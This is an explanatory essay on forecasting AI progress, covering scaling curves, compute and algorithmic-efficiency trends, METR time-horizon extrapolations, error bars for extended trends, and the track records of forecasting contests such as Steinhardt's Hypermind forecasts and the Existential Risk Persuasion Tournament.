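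Mathematics was the main exception. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Some of that increase may come from longer initial training, since models of the same size can be trained with more compute. Even so, a forecaster who treated a curve fitted to the early models as a limit for models of that size would have been wrong by about 90 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

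The difference arises partly because post-training adds more on some tasks than on others. Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A forecast from initial training compute is therefore more useful for knowledge tests than for tasks that developers are learning to train for.

### When to trust a predicted score

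A predicted task score is worth trusting if smaller models already score clearly above chance, the curve has correctly predicted the score of a larger model left out of the fit, and the data, prompts and post-training will stay the same. The forecaster should extend the curve no further than she did to predict that larger model's score, and her prediction interval should be at least as wide as the error in that test.

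Suppose a forecaster fits a curve to the task scores of runs of up to 10^22 calculations, and its prediction for a run five times as large is off by 3 points. She can then refit the curve with that run included and forecast the score at 2.5 × 10^23 calculations, with a margin of at least 3 points on either side. A run of 10^25 calculations would be 200 times as large as the largest run in her data. She may still be able to forecast its loss, but she should give a wide range for its task score.

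Forecasters should be especially cautious about extrapolating a falling trend, even one that passes the held-out test. On Hindsight Neglect, a test among the smaller models might well have confirmed that larger ones do worse. If scores are falling because models have learned a misleading pattern, the forecaster should allow for the possibility that a later model will stop making the mistake.

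## Putting a date on the forecast

A scaling curve can predict what score a training run of 2.5 × 10^23 calculations will reach, but not when anyone will carry out that run. A forecaster can estimate the date in two ways. She can estimate how fast the inputs will grow and then apply the curve, or she can ignore the inputs and extend the past trend in scores. The first method takes more work, but it lets her ask what would happen if an input grew more slowly. The second needs only past scores and their dates, but its forecast depends heavily on which years she includes.

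### Growth in training compute

In 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis of the largest AI experiments of the previous six years. Compute had doubled every 3.5 months, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned only through self-play. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Carey (2018) asked how long anyone could afford this growth.

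AlphaGo Zero had probably cost about $10 million. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold almost every year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of these experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. That is 2,000 times the cost of AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 tenfold increases, which would take 3.7 to 4.6 years. A government spending 1% of American GDP could sustain the trend for five or six years, and specialized hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper might add three or four more. The trend therefore had to end within 3.5 to 10 years.

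Carey presented these figures as upper limits, and growth fell behind the trend well before reaching them. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations a second for a day). At the 2018 rate, the largest training run would have been about 460 times as large by May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Some companies may have done larger runs privately, but probably not 200 times larger. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years.

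Training compute kept growing, but more slowly. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that it had grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, doubling every five or six months. At a factor of 4.5 a year, compute grows about 1,800-fold in five years, while at the 2018 rate it would have grown about 145,000-fold. The 2018 trend ended on an unusually large run, which made the slope too steep.

### Efficiency of algorithms

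Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues separated this effect from the growth in compute with the formula

C = k × ln F + b

where C is a model's capability on their scale (GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65), F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since models in one family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by about 0.30 units a year at the frontier. Getting the same 0.30 units from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about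 sixfold each year.

The estimate depends greatly on which family supplies k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly gain in efficiency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

If k is low, compute explains less of the past improvement and algorithms explain more. Each unit of improvement is also equivalent to more compute, because compute produces so little improvement. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why LLaMA 3.1 gave such a low value and were more suspicious of it, but they had no strong reason to leave it out.

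The estimates also differ because researchers measure different things. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate of the yearly efficiency gain rose from sixfold to ninefold. An earlier study by some of the same researchers measured efficiency by loss on text, which doesn't capture what post-training adds to task scores, and found a gain of about threefold a year. Efficiency may also improve faster for large training runs than for small ones, which would make any single figure misleading, but there wasn't enough data to test this.

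The differences between the three families' estimates have little effect on a forecast that assumes steady growth. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If compute grew 4.5 times a year, it contributed k × ln 4.5, and adding the matching rise in b gives 0.57, 0.56 and 0.58 units for the three families. The split between compute and efficiency varies by family, but the total is nearly the same. A forecaster does have to take k and the efficiency gain from the same family, because combining LLaMA 2's k with LLaMA 3.1's twentyfold gain would give 0.90 units a year, far faster than anything in the data.

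The causes matter if the growth rate of one of the inputs changes. Using the average k, another gain of 1.05 units, the same as from GPT-4 to GPT-5, takes 23 months if compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and about 30 months if its growth slows to twofold a year. It may take longer than 30 months, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so slower compute growth would probably make b rise more slowly too.

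### Research effort and the contribution of AI

People used to do nearly all the research that improves algorithms, and their total effort grew about as fast as companies could hire. AI systems now do part of this work. If they speed it up, they help produce better systems, which may speed it up further, so extending a trend from before AI contributed could greatly underestimate the pace of progress.

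The most detailed evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR found that the company's models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, progress that used to take two years would take about 13 months (9 to 16 across the interval). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

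The formula suggests that compute supplied a little under half of the gains at the frontier as a whole. If the same was true of Anthropic's earlier gains, everything else must have sped up by a factor of about 2.7 for the total to speed up by a factor of 1.9.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls and interviews, users of its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These are guesses about a hypothetical and may be wrong. But even if the figure is accurate, research wouldn't be 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up 52% of the work twelvefold and the rest not at all, the total time falls to 0.48 + 0.52/12, or about 52% of what it was, and progress is 1.9 times as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish could easily account for the 48% that AI doesn't speed up.

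The acceleration is also clearer inside Anthropic than outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's earlier estimates of the acceleration, in documents published with its models, were at least 1.5 times and then about 1.7 times. The figure reached 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. The delay between a capability first existing and the public being able to use it may therefore grow. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report that matters most for extending the trend.

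Naam uses OpenAI's data on real research tasks to reach a very different conclusion. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's AI systems completed inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly than the METR trend or AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid progress, would imply. He thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is widening every month.

Both findings could be true. METR measured benchmark scores at Anthropic, while Naam's figures cover messier work at OpenAI. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released comparable detail. Faster gains on benchmarks might not carry over to long research projects. If they don't, the feedback from better AI to faster research will be weaker than one would infer from the 1.9. A forecaster who wants to include this feedback should run her calculation both with and without it, because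 four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle the question for the others.

### How the choice of years changes the date

The second route extends a past trend and requires none of these estimates. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can take the latest value and keep doubling it. With its second set of tasks, METR found a doubling time of 196 days on data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

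The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes when it came out in November 2025. For the February forecast, 73 days later, the long-run rate gives 320 × 2^(73/196), or 414 minutes. The last column gives the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Data since | Doubling time | Forecast for early February 2026 | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
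| 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7.9 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of which years to fit shifts the task length forecast ten weeks ahead by two and a half hours, and the forecast date for month-long tasks by 17 months. The uncertainty within each range of years is also large. For the data since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time was 107 to 161 days, which by itself moves the date for month-long tasks to anywhere between May 2027 and February 2028.

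Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026. Aigazine reported that METR first put its horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. All three forecasts were too low. In March METR corrected the fitting mistake that had inflated recent values, and the estimate fell to just under 12 hours. The forecasts are still too low, because the correction also lowered the horizons of other recent models. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the maximum of 20%, the three forecasts become 5.5, 6.3 and 7.5 hours.

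The result still isn't strong evidence for a faster trend. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so doubling every 89 days gives a range of 5 to 21 hours for Opus 4.6. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the forecast from the long-run rate. The original figures for these two models imply a new doubling time of 51 days, but that estimate mostly reflects noise.

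*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) shows one way to handle the choice of years. In January 2026 its author calculated that the long-run rate implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might recently have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours. A month later she thought even that was much too conservative. Nobody could have used METR's tasks at the time to check whether she was right, because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

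A recent window is better if the cause of the faster growth will last, and worse if the speed-up was temporary or comes from the scale used to measure it. The scale could be responsible, since Nguyen and Fithian found that gains between 2 and 30 minutes were unusually easy. But growth didn't slow once the horizon passed 30 minutes. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.6 to 60 minutes, doubling about every 117 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, it doubled every 113 days. Since each doubling above 30 minutes should be harder, this looks like a real acceleration, although each rate is calculated from only two models.

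The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR switched to its second task set, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 because the estimates went down for older models and up for newer ones.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people matter less for the slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for failed human attempts and for times based on very few people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope, but it still changes the forecast date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about three and a half months with the 89-day doubling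 time and eight months with the 196-day one.

Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. METR suspects that its longest tasks take less time than recorded, and one rough estimate would cut the newest models' horizons by 30% to correct for this. There would then be about half a doubling fewer between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5, out of nearly six, so the doubling time would be about a tenth longer. The bias could be larger if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without data that METR hadn't published.

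### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Every date in the table assumes that growth stays exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argued that an S-shaped curve fitted the data at least as well. They fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. On this curve, growth was fastest at the inflection point, 6 June 2025, and slowed afterwards.

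The curve fitted the data very closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison was unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledged. They chose their curve to minimise squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. On Ge and colleagues' measure, a ten-minute error counts the same whether a model's horizon is five minutes or three hours, so the newest models largely determine the fit. Ge and colleagues also tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

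METR replies to proposals of this kind that tiny differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. It had tried such a curve in its original paper and placed the inflection point far in the future. The two groups got very different answers from similar data, which supports METR's objection. METR also said it had seen no sign of growth slowing.

Later models soon passed the simple S-curve's ceiling. Such a curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. The leading models released between April and August 2025 had horizons of 94 to 138 minutes on METR's original tasks, so the ceiling must have been roughly three to four and a half hours. Opus 4.5, which wasn't among the 15 models, came out days after the last of them and had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours. METR had changed its tasks in between, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%,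 but raising the ceiling by the same amount would bring it to only about seven hours.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for *reasoning*, the ability to work through a problem in many written steps, which developers began to train explicitly in 2024. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also proved that multiplying a series of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points produces rapid growth until the last curve levels off. On this account, the exponential trend lasts only as long as new methods arrive to replace those whose gains are leveling off.

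This model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, so earlier results can't be used to distinguish them. Both underestimated Opus 4.6. The first useful test is METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America, it found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. This counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work a computer can check. Kinniment and colleagues, who wrote the update, also warned in its title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

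The argument about breakthroughs still holds even though the simple S-curve failed. A forecaster can't tell from the fit whether developers will find another method as useful as reasoning. That question hardly matters for a six-month forecast, because methods already in use usually have some improvement left. It may be the most important question for a five-year forecast, and she can handle it as she would have handled neural networks in Go, by making a separate forecast for each case and giving each a weight.

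### The change of slope in 2024

The same problem appears on the capability scale, where steady progress is a straight line. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier and estimated from the data that they met in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, almost twice as fast. METR's horizon sped up similarly, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four.

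Over three years, the two slopes give forecasts 1.0 units apart, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Under the paper's conversion between the two scales, the corresponding time horizons differ by a factor of about 40.

They also tested whether this method could detect such a change as it happened. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, it usually found a doubling of the slope within two or three months. But in simulations where the slope never changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has recently accelerated, and that the method would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time. If the method reports an acceleration, the chance that it is real is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8 × 0.38), or 37%. That result should raise her estimate, but she should keep more than half of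 her weight on the old slope until other evidence arrives.

The slope found for 2024 was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. The timing of the break is a little puzzling, because it comes several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, to which Ho and colleagues attribute much of the later progress. There are so few frontier models that the date of the break is probably uncertain by at least several months.

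### Error bars for an extended trend

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far off a forecast is likely to be when it extends a past trend. They studied the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. Many of these costs fall roughly exponentially. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a technology's cost falls less than expected one year, the next year's change starts from that higher cost, and the cost doesn't tend to return to the old trend line.

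A forecaster estimates the average change from the last m periods and extends it τ periods ahead. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the variance of her error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over τ periods. The second comes from her error in the slope, which the forecast multiplies by τ. The two are equal when τ = m, and the second is larger when she forecasts further ahead than her data reach back.

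Since she must also estimate K, her interval should use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution when m is small.

Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from past dates and comparing them with what happened. Using five years of data for each forecast, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as expected, once they accounted for how one year's shock tends to carry over into the next. However, they included only technologies whose improvement over the whole record was statistically significant. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies these would be, so the errors in real use might have been somewhat larger.

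The same calculation works for AI capability. Ho and colleagues' scale already behaves like a logarithm, since equal steps on it correspond to equal multiples of the time horizon. At six-month intervals, the best of the notable models they list have these values.

| Date | Best listed model | Capability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.60 | |
| September 2023 | GPT-4 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
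| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 0.07 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 2.16 | 0.49 |
| March 2025 | o3-mini | 2.29 | 0.13 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.65 | 0.36 |

The five changes average 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.207. For a forecast three years ahead, τ is 6 and m is 5, so τ + τ²/m = 6 + 7.2 = 13.2. The standard error is therefore 0.207 × √13.2, or 0.75. With four degrees of freedom, an 80% interval extends 1.533 standard errors on each side of the forecast.

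| Forecast for | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 2.86 | 2.51 to 3.21 |
| September 2026 | 3.07 | 2.54 to 3.60 |
| September 2028 | 3.91 | 2.76 to 5.06 |

The one-year forecast did well. Epoch's recent rate of about 14 index points a year corresponds to 0.5 or 0.6 of these units, which would put the frontier at about 3.2 in September 2026. But the interval was wide enough to include almost any plausible result, and its lower end, 2.54, would have required the best models to get worse.

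The interval should be wider still if shocks carry over from one period to the next. If half of each shock carries over, Farmer and Lafond's extended formula widens the three-year interval by about a quarter. They also found that technologies that improve quickly tend to be more erratic, so error bars taken from a slowly improving technology would be too narrow for AI.

Ho and colleagues gave a much narrower range. Their 95% interval for the slope was 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, which gives values of 4.0 to 4.7 three years after GPT-5. That range covers only uncertainty about the slope of a fixed line, whereas the random-walk model lets the line shift, as it seems to have done in 2024. Five changes are too few to estimate K well, so the random-walk interval may be too wide, but the narrower one doesn't allow for another break.

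To turn these intervals into dates, the forecaster chooses a level of capability and finds when each edge of the interval reaches it. For example, models will be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they reach a level of 3.49. The central forecast reaches that level in September 2027, the upper edge in July 2026 and the lower edge in the spring of 2034. Although the capability interval is symmetrical, the date interval extends about 14 months before the central date and six and a half years after it, because a slow trend takes much longer to cover the same distance. The forecaster could therefore give a 10% chance by July 2026, 50% by September 2027 and 90% by the spring of 2034, which summarizes the forecast better than "September 2027, give or take two years".

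## Forecasting a year or two ahead: itemised estimates and tournaments

Farmer and Lafond's intervals depend only on past results. Forecasters looking a year or two ahead can usually also consider which methods work but have not yet been combined in one system, which mistakes leading systems still make, and what other informed people expect. They learn fairly soon whether they were right, so short forecasts have a better record to study than long ones.

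### The contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The others were Something Something v2, which tests whether a system recognises what happens in a video, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system.

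| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, but the results on the altered pictures were lower than they had forecast.

The MATH error came from a single system, Minerva, a language model with extra training in mathematics. Google published Minerva's results on the day the forecast fell due, and they raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the large error would have been in the 2023 forecast of 21%. Even so, the forecasters had badly underestimated the improvement, since they didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025.

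*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) explains that Minerva combined several improvements. Google started from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it further on web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas that earlier data collection had often removed. Google also prompted the model to write out its reasoning, had it answer each question many times, and took the most common answer, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually only one right answer. This majority vote added almost 17 points. Size mattered less, since the full model scored only 7 points more than a version with 62 billion parameters.

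A trend line could not have shown any of this in 2021, when apparently only GPT-2 and GPT-3 had results on MATH. With so few attempts, the low scores were weak evidence of how hard the test would be for someone who worked on it. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication. A forecaster who knew of such cases could reasonably have kept a median near 13% for MATH, but should have given a much higher probability to a large jump.

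Lack of effort and limits in the software may explain part of the error. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's software restricted how wide some distributions could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, and did not limit how wide its distribution could be. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH record would be above 50.3% in 2026. Steinhardt had found even the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly high.

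### A forecast built from a list

In July 2022 Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group on a forecast for June 2023. They listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how many percentage points each might add.

| Source of improvement | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among answers than majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | The smaller Minerva found a correct solution to at least 68% of problems in 256 tries, 25 points more than voting picked out |
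| More training on mathematics | about 5 | Minerva hadn't yet gone through its whole mathematical collection once |
| A base model trained on more text for its size | 4 | PaLM had too little text by Hoffmann and colleagues' rule |
| Better prompts for written reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | Many researchers were working on it |
| A larger model | about 2 | Making Minerva 8.7 times as large had added 7 |

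Better data collection might add a little more. The middle values add up to about 23 points, but not all of these changes were certain to happen. If a large organisation tried to improve the score, Steinhardt forecast a median gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28.

Steinhardt then estimated the chance that nobody would make significant progress. Six record-setting language models had appeared since the start of 2019, about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in a year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. For major papers on mathematics he assumed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. The chance of neither would be 6% if the two were independent, and 18% if a year without a new language model always meant a year without a mathematics paper. He settled on 12%.

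He combined this with the list by intuition, but the overall median is easy to calculate. A year of almost no progress has 12% of the probability, so another 38 percentage points must lie below the median. These come from the 88% assigned to years with progress, and 38/88 is about 43%, so the overall median is the 43rd percentile of the forecast for those years. That is a gain of about 19 points, which gives a score of 69%.

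The past trend gave a similar figure. Steinhardt estimated that the score had risen about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. (The dates he gives imply about 2.7.) Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier rate, which gave 71%.

His own median was also 71% at first, but he raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and another 10% to one above 90%. Hypermind's median was 64.1%.

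For MMLU, Steinhardt relied more on the trend because more people had already worked on the benchmark. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the test's 57, it scored 54.9% and Minerva scored 75.0%. A model with the strengths of both would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, and score 74.2%. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would build one. Other improvements might then add 5 points, bringing the score to 79%, or progress at three quarters of the past rate of 1.2 points a month might add 10.8 points over the year, bringing it to 85%. After allowing for the possibility of a year without new models, he chose a median of 82%.

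This method counts the 6.7 points in full, although he thought there was a 35% chance that nobody would get them. It also adds a year of the trend, which presumably already includes gains of this kind. If he had started from the actual record, adding 10.8 points would have brought the score to only 78%.

### How the items turned out

In June 2023, the best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best score on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons.

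A version of GPT-4 with some further training set the MATH record. Steinhardt divided the gain roughly as follows.

| Source of improvement | Estimated points |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct, step-by-step solutions | 8 |
| A larger model than Minerva | 5 |
| A better balance between model size and training text | 4 |
| More training text | 2 |
| Less extra training on mathematics than Minerva had | −1 |

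He had listed better balance and larger size, although size added more than he expected. Step-by-step solutions added 8 points, which was within his range for written reasoning, but he had been thinking of better prompts rather than further training. He had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more text too. He also hadn't considered that a record-setting model might be worse than the old one in some respect. For example, GPT-4's extra mathematical training used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with Minerva's 26 billion.

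This check is weaker than the check on the total. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-4's size or training data, so Steinhardt had to guess the contributions after he knew their sum. He based the 8 points partly on a similar technique that had raised another model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%. His estimates add up to 18 points, but the score rose by 19.3.

The largest item on his list also nearly counted. The researchers who set the record had a better way to choose among answers, which added about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the question's rules excluded. With those points, the score would have been about 80%, around the 68th percentile of his forecast, and the forecast would still have been good. But an item can succeed technically and add nothing to the official result, so a forecaster needs to read the rules before adding up the items.

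He had expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from general improvements in language models, and it did. GPT-4 set the record without written reasoning or a system for looking up facts. He had probably underestimated how much scaling alone would add.

Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd level with or slightly above himself, and Hypermind last. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, lower than the score he calculated for a simple combination of two existing models. With only two results per forecaster, this ranking is suggestive at best. Steinhardt's list made his reasoning easy to correct, and next time he would include more training text and an "other" category.

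### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and could revise their answers. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates, and also rewarded persuasive explanations.

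By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
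|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts. The experts' 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad was close to Christiano's 8% and about half of Yudkowsky's 16%.

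For someone who had trusted the two groups equally, the four results give odds of between about 3 to 1 and 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, probably nearer the lower figure. Multiplying the four ratios of the groups' probabilities gives 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent, and the same few language models drove most of them. If the four results together count as only one, the odds are about 3 to 1.

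Part of the superforecasters' difficulty was timing. Steinhardt noted that in the first stage, around July 2022, they put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50% or was about to. The experts' forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva sooner. The superforecasters raised their forecasts by the final stage, but the table shows they didn't raise them enough.

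The tournament's forecasters also expected the inputs to grow slowly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with the values Epoch AI used in a long-range model. The superforecasters' forecasts imply that spending on training would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' imply 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch's model used 34% to 91.4%. Over three years, growth of 11% a year multiplies spending by 1.4, while 91.4% multiplies it by 7. Rates for a long-range model don't directly test forecasts for 2024, but someone who expects spending to grow this slowly has little reason to expect a jump in scores.

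The experts' advantage in AI may not come from knowing more about AI. On climate technology, both groups overestimated progress, and the experts were further off. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60, while the actual amount was 0.01. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI, where change was fast, but less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate.

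### Simple rules and medians

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two rules that require no knowledge of the subject: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule over the 38 questions, although they did far better than educated members of the public.

This is less bad for the forecasters than it sounds, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. If an event with a 5% chance doesn't happen, a rule that always assigns 0% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while a forecaster who correctly says 5% gets 0.0025. If the event did happen, the rule would get 1, the worst possible score, but in a short series of such questions it's possible that none of the events happens.

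The comparison also provides little evidence about AI questions on their own. A no-change rule applied to MMLU in July 2022 would have predicted 67.5% for 2024, but GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by the spring of 2023, so almost any forecaster who expected progress would have beaten the rule. The trend rule is harder to judge because its forecast for 2024 depends on how it treats the 100% ceiling. At Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month, the MATH score would have reached that ceiling before the end of 2023. A trend rule with a built-in slowdown might have done very well, but choosing the slowdown takes the judgement that the rule is supposed to replace.

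The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

Suppose five people forecast a score of 55%, 62%, 70%, 78% and 90%, and the result is 69.6%. Their errors average about 10 points, but the median is off by only 0.4 because some guesses were too high and others too low. If they had instead forecast 45%, 50%, 54%, 58% and 63%, their errors would average 15.6 points, and the median would be off by the same amount. All five would be too low, and combining forecasts can't remove an error they share. The errors in the tournament's AI forecasts were mostly shared in this way.

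### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey about AI progress in 2025, run by the website AI Digest. Epoch AI analysed the answers of the survey's 421 participants, most of whom had found it through X or AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually inclined to expect fast progress.

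The survey covered five benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench uses problems from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple tasks on a computer. The other two were SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The starting scores below include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

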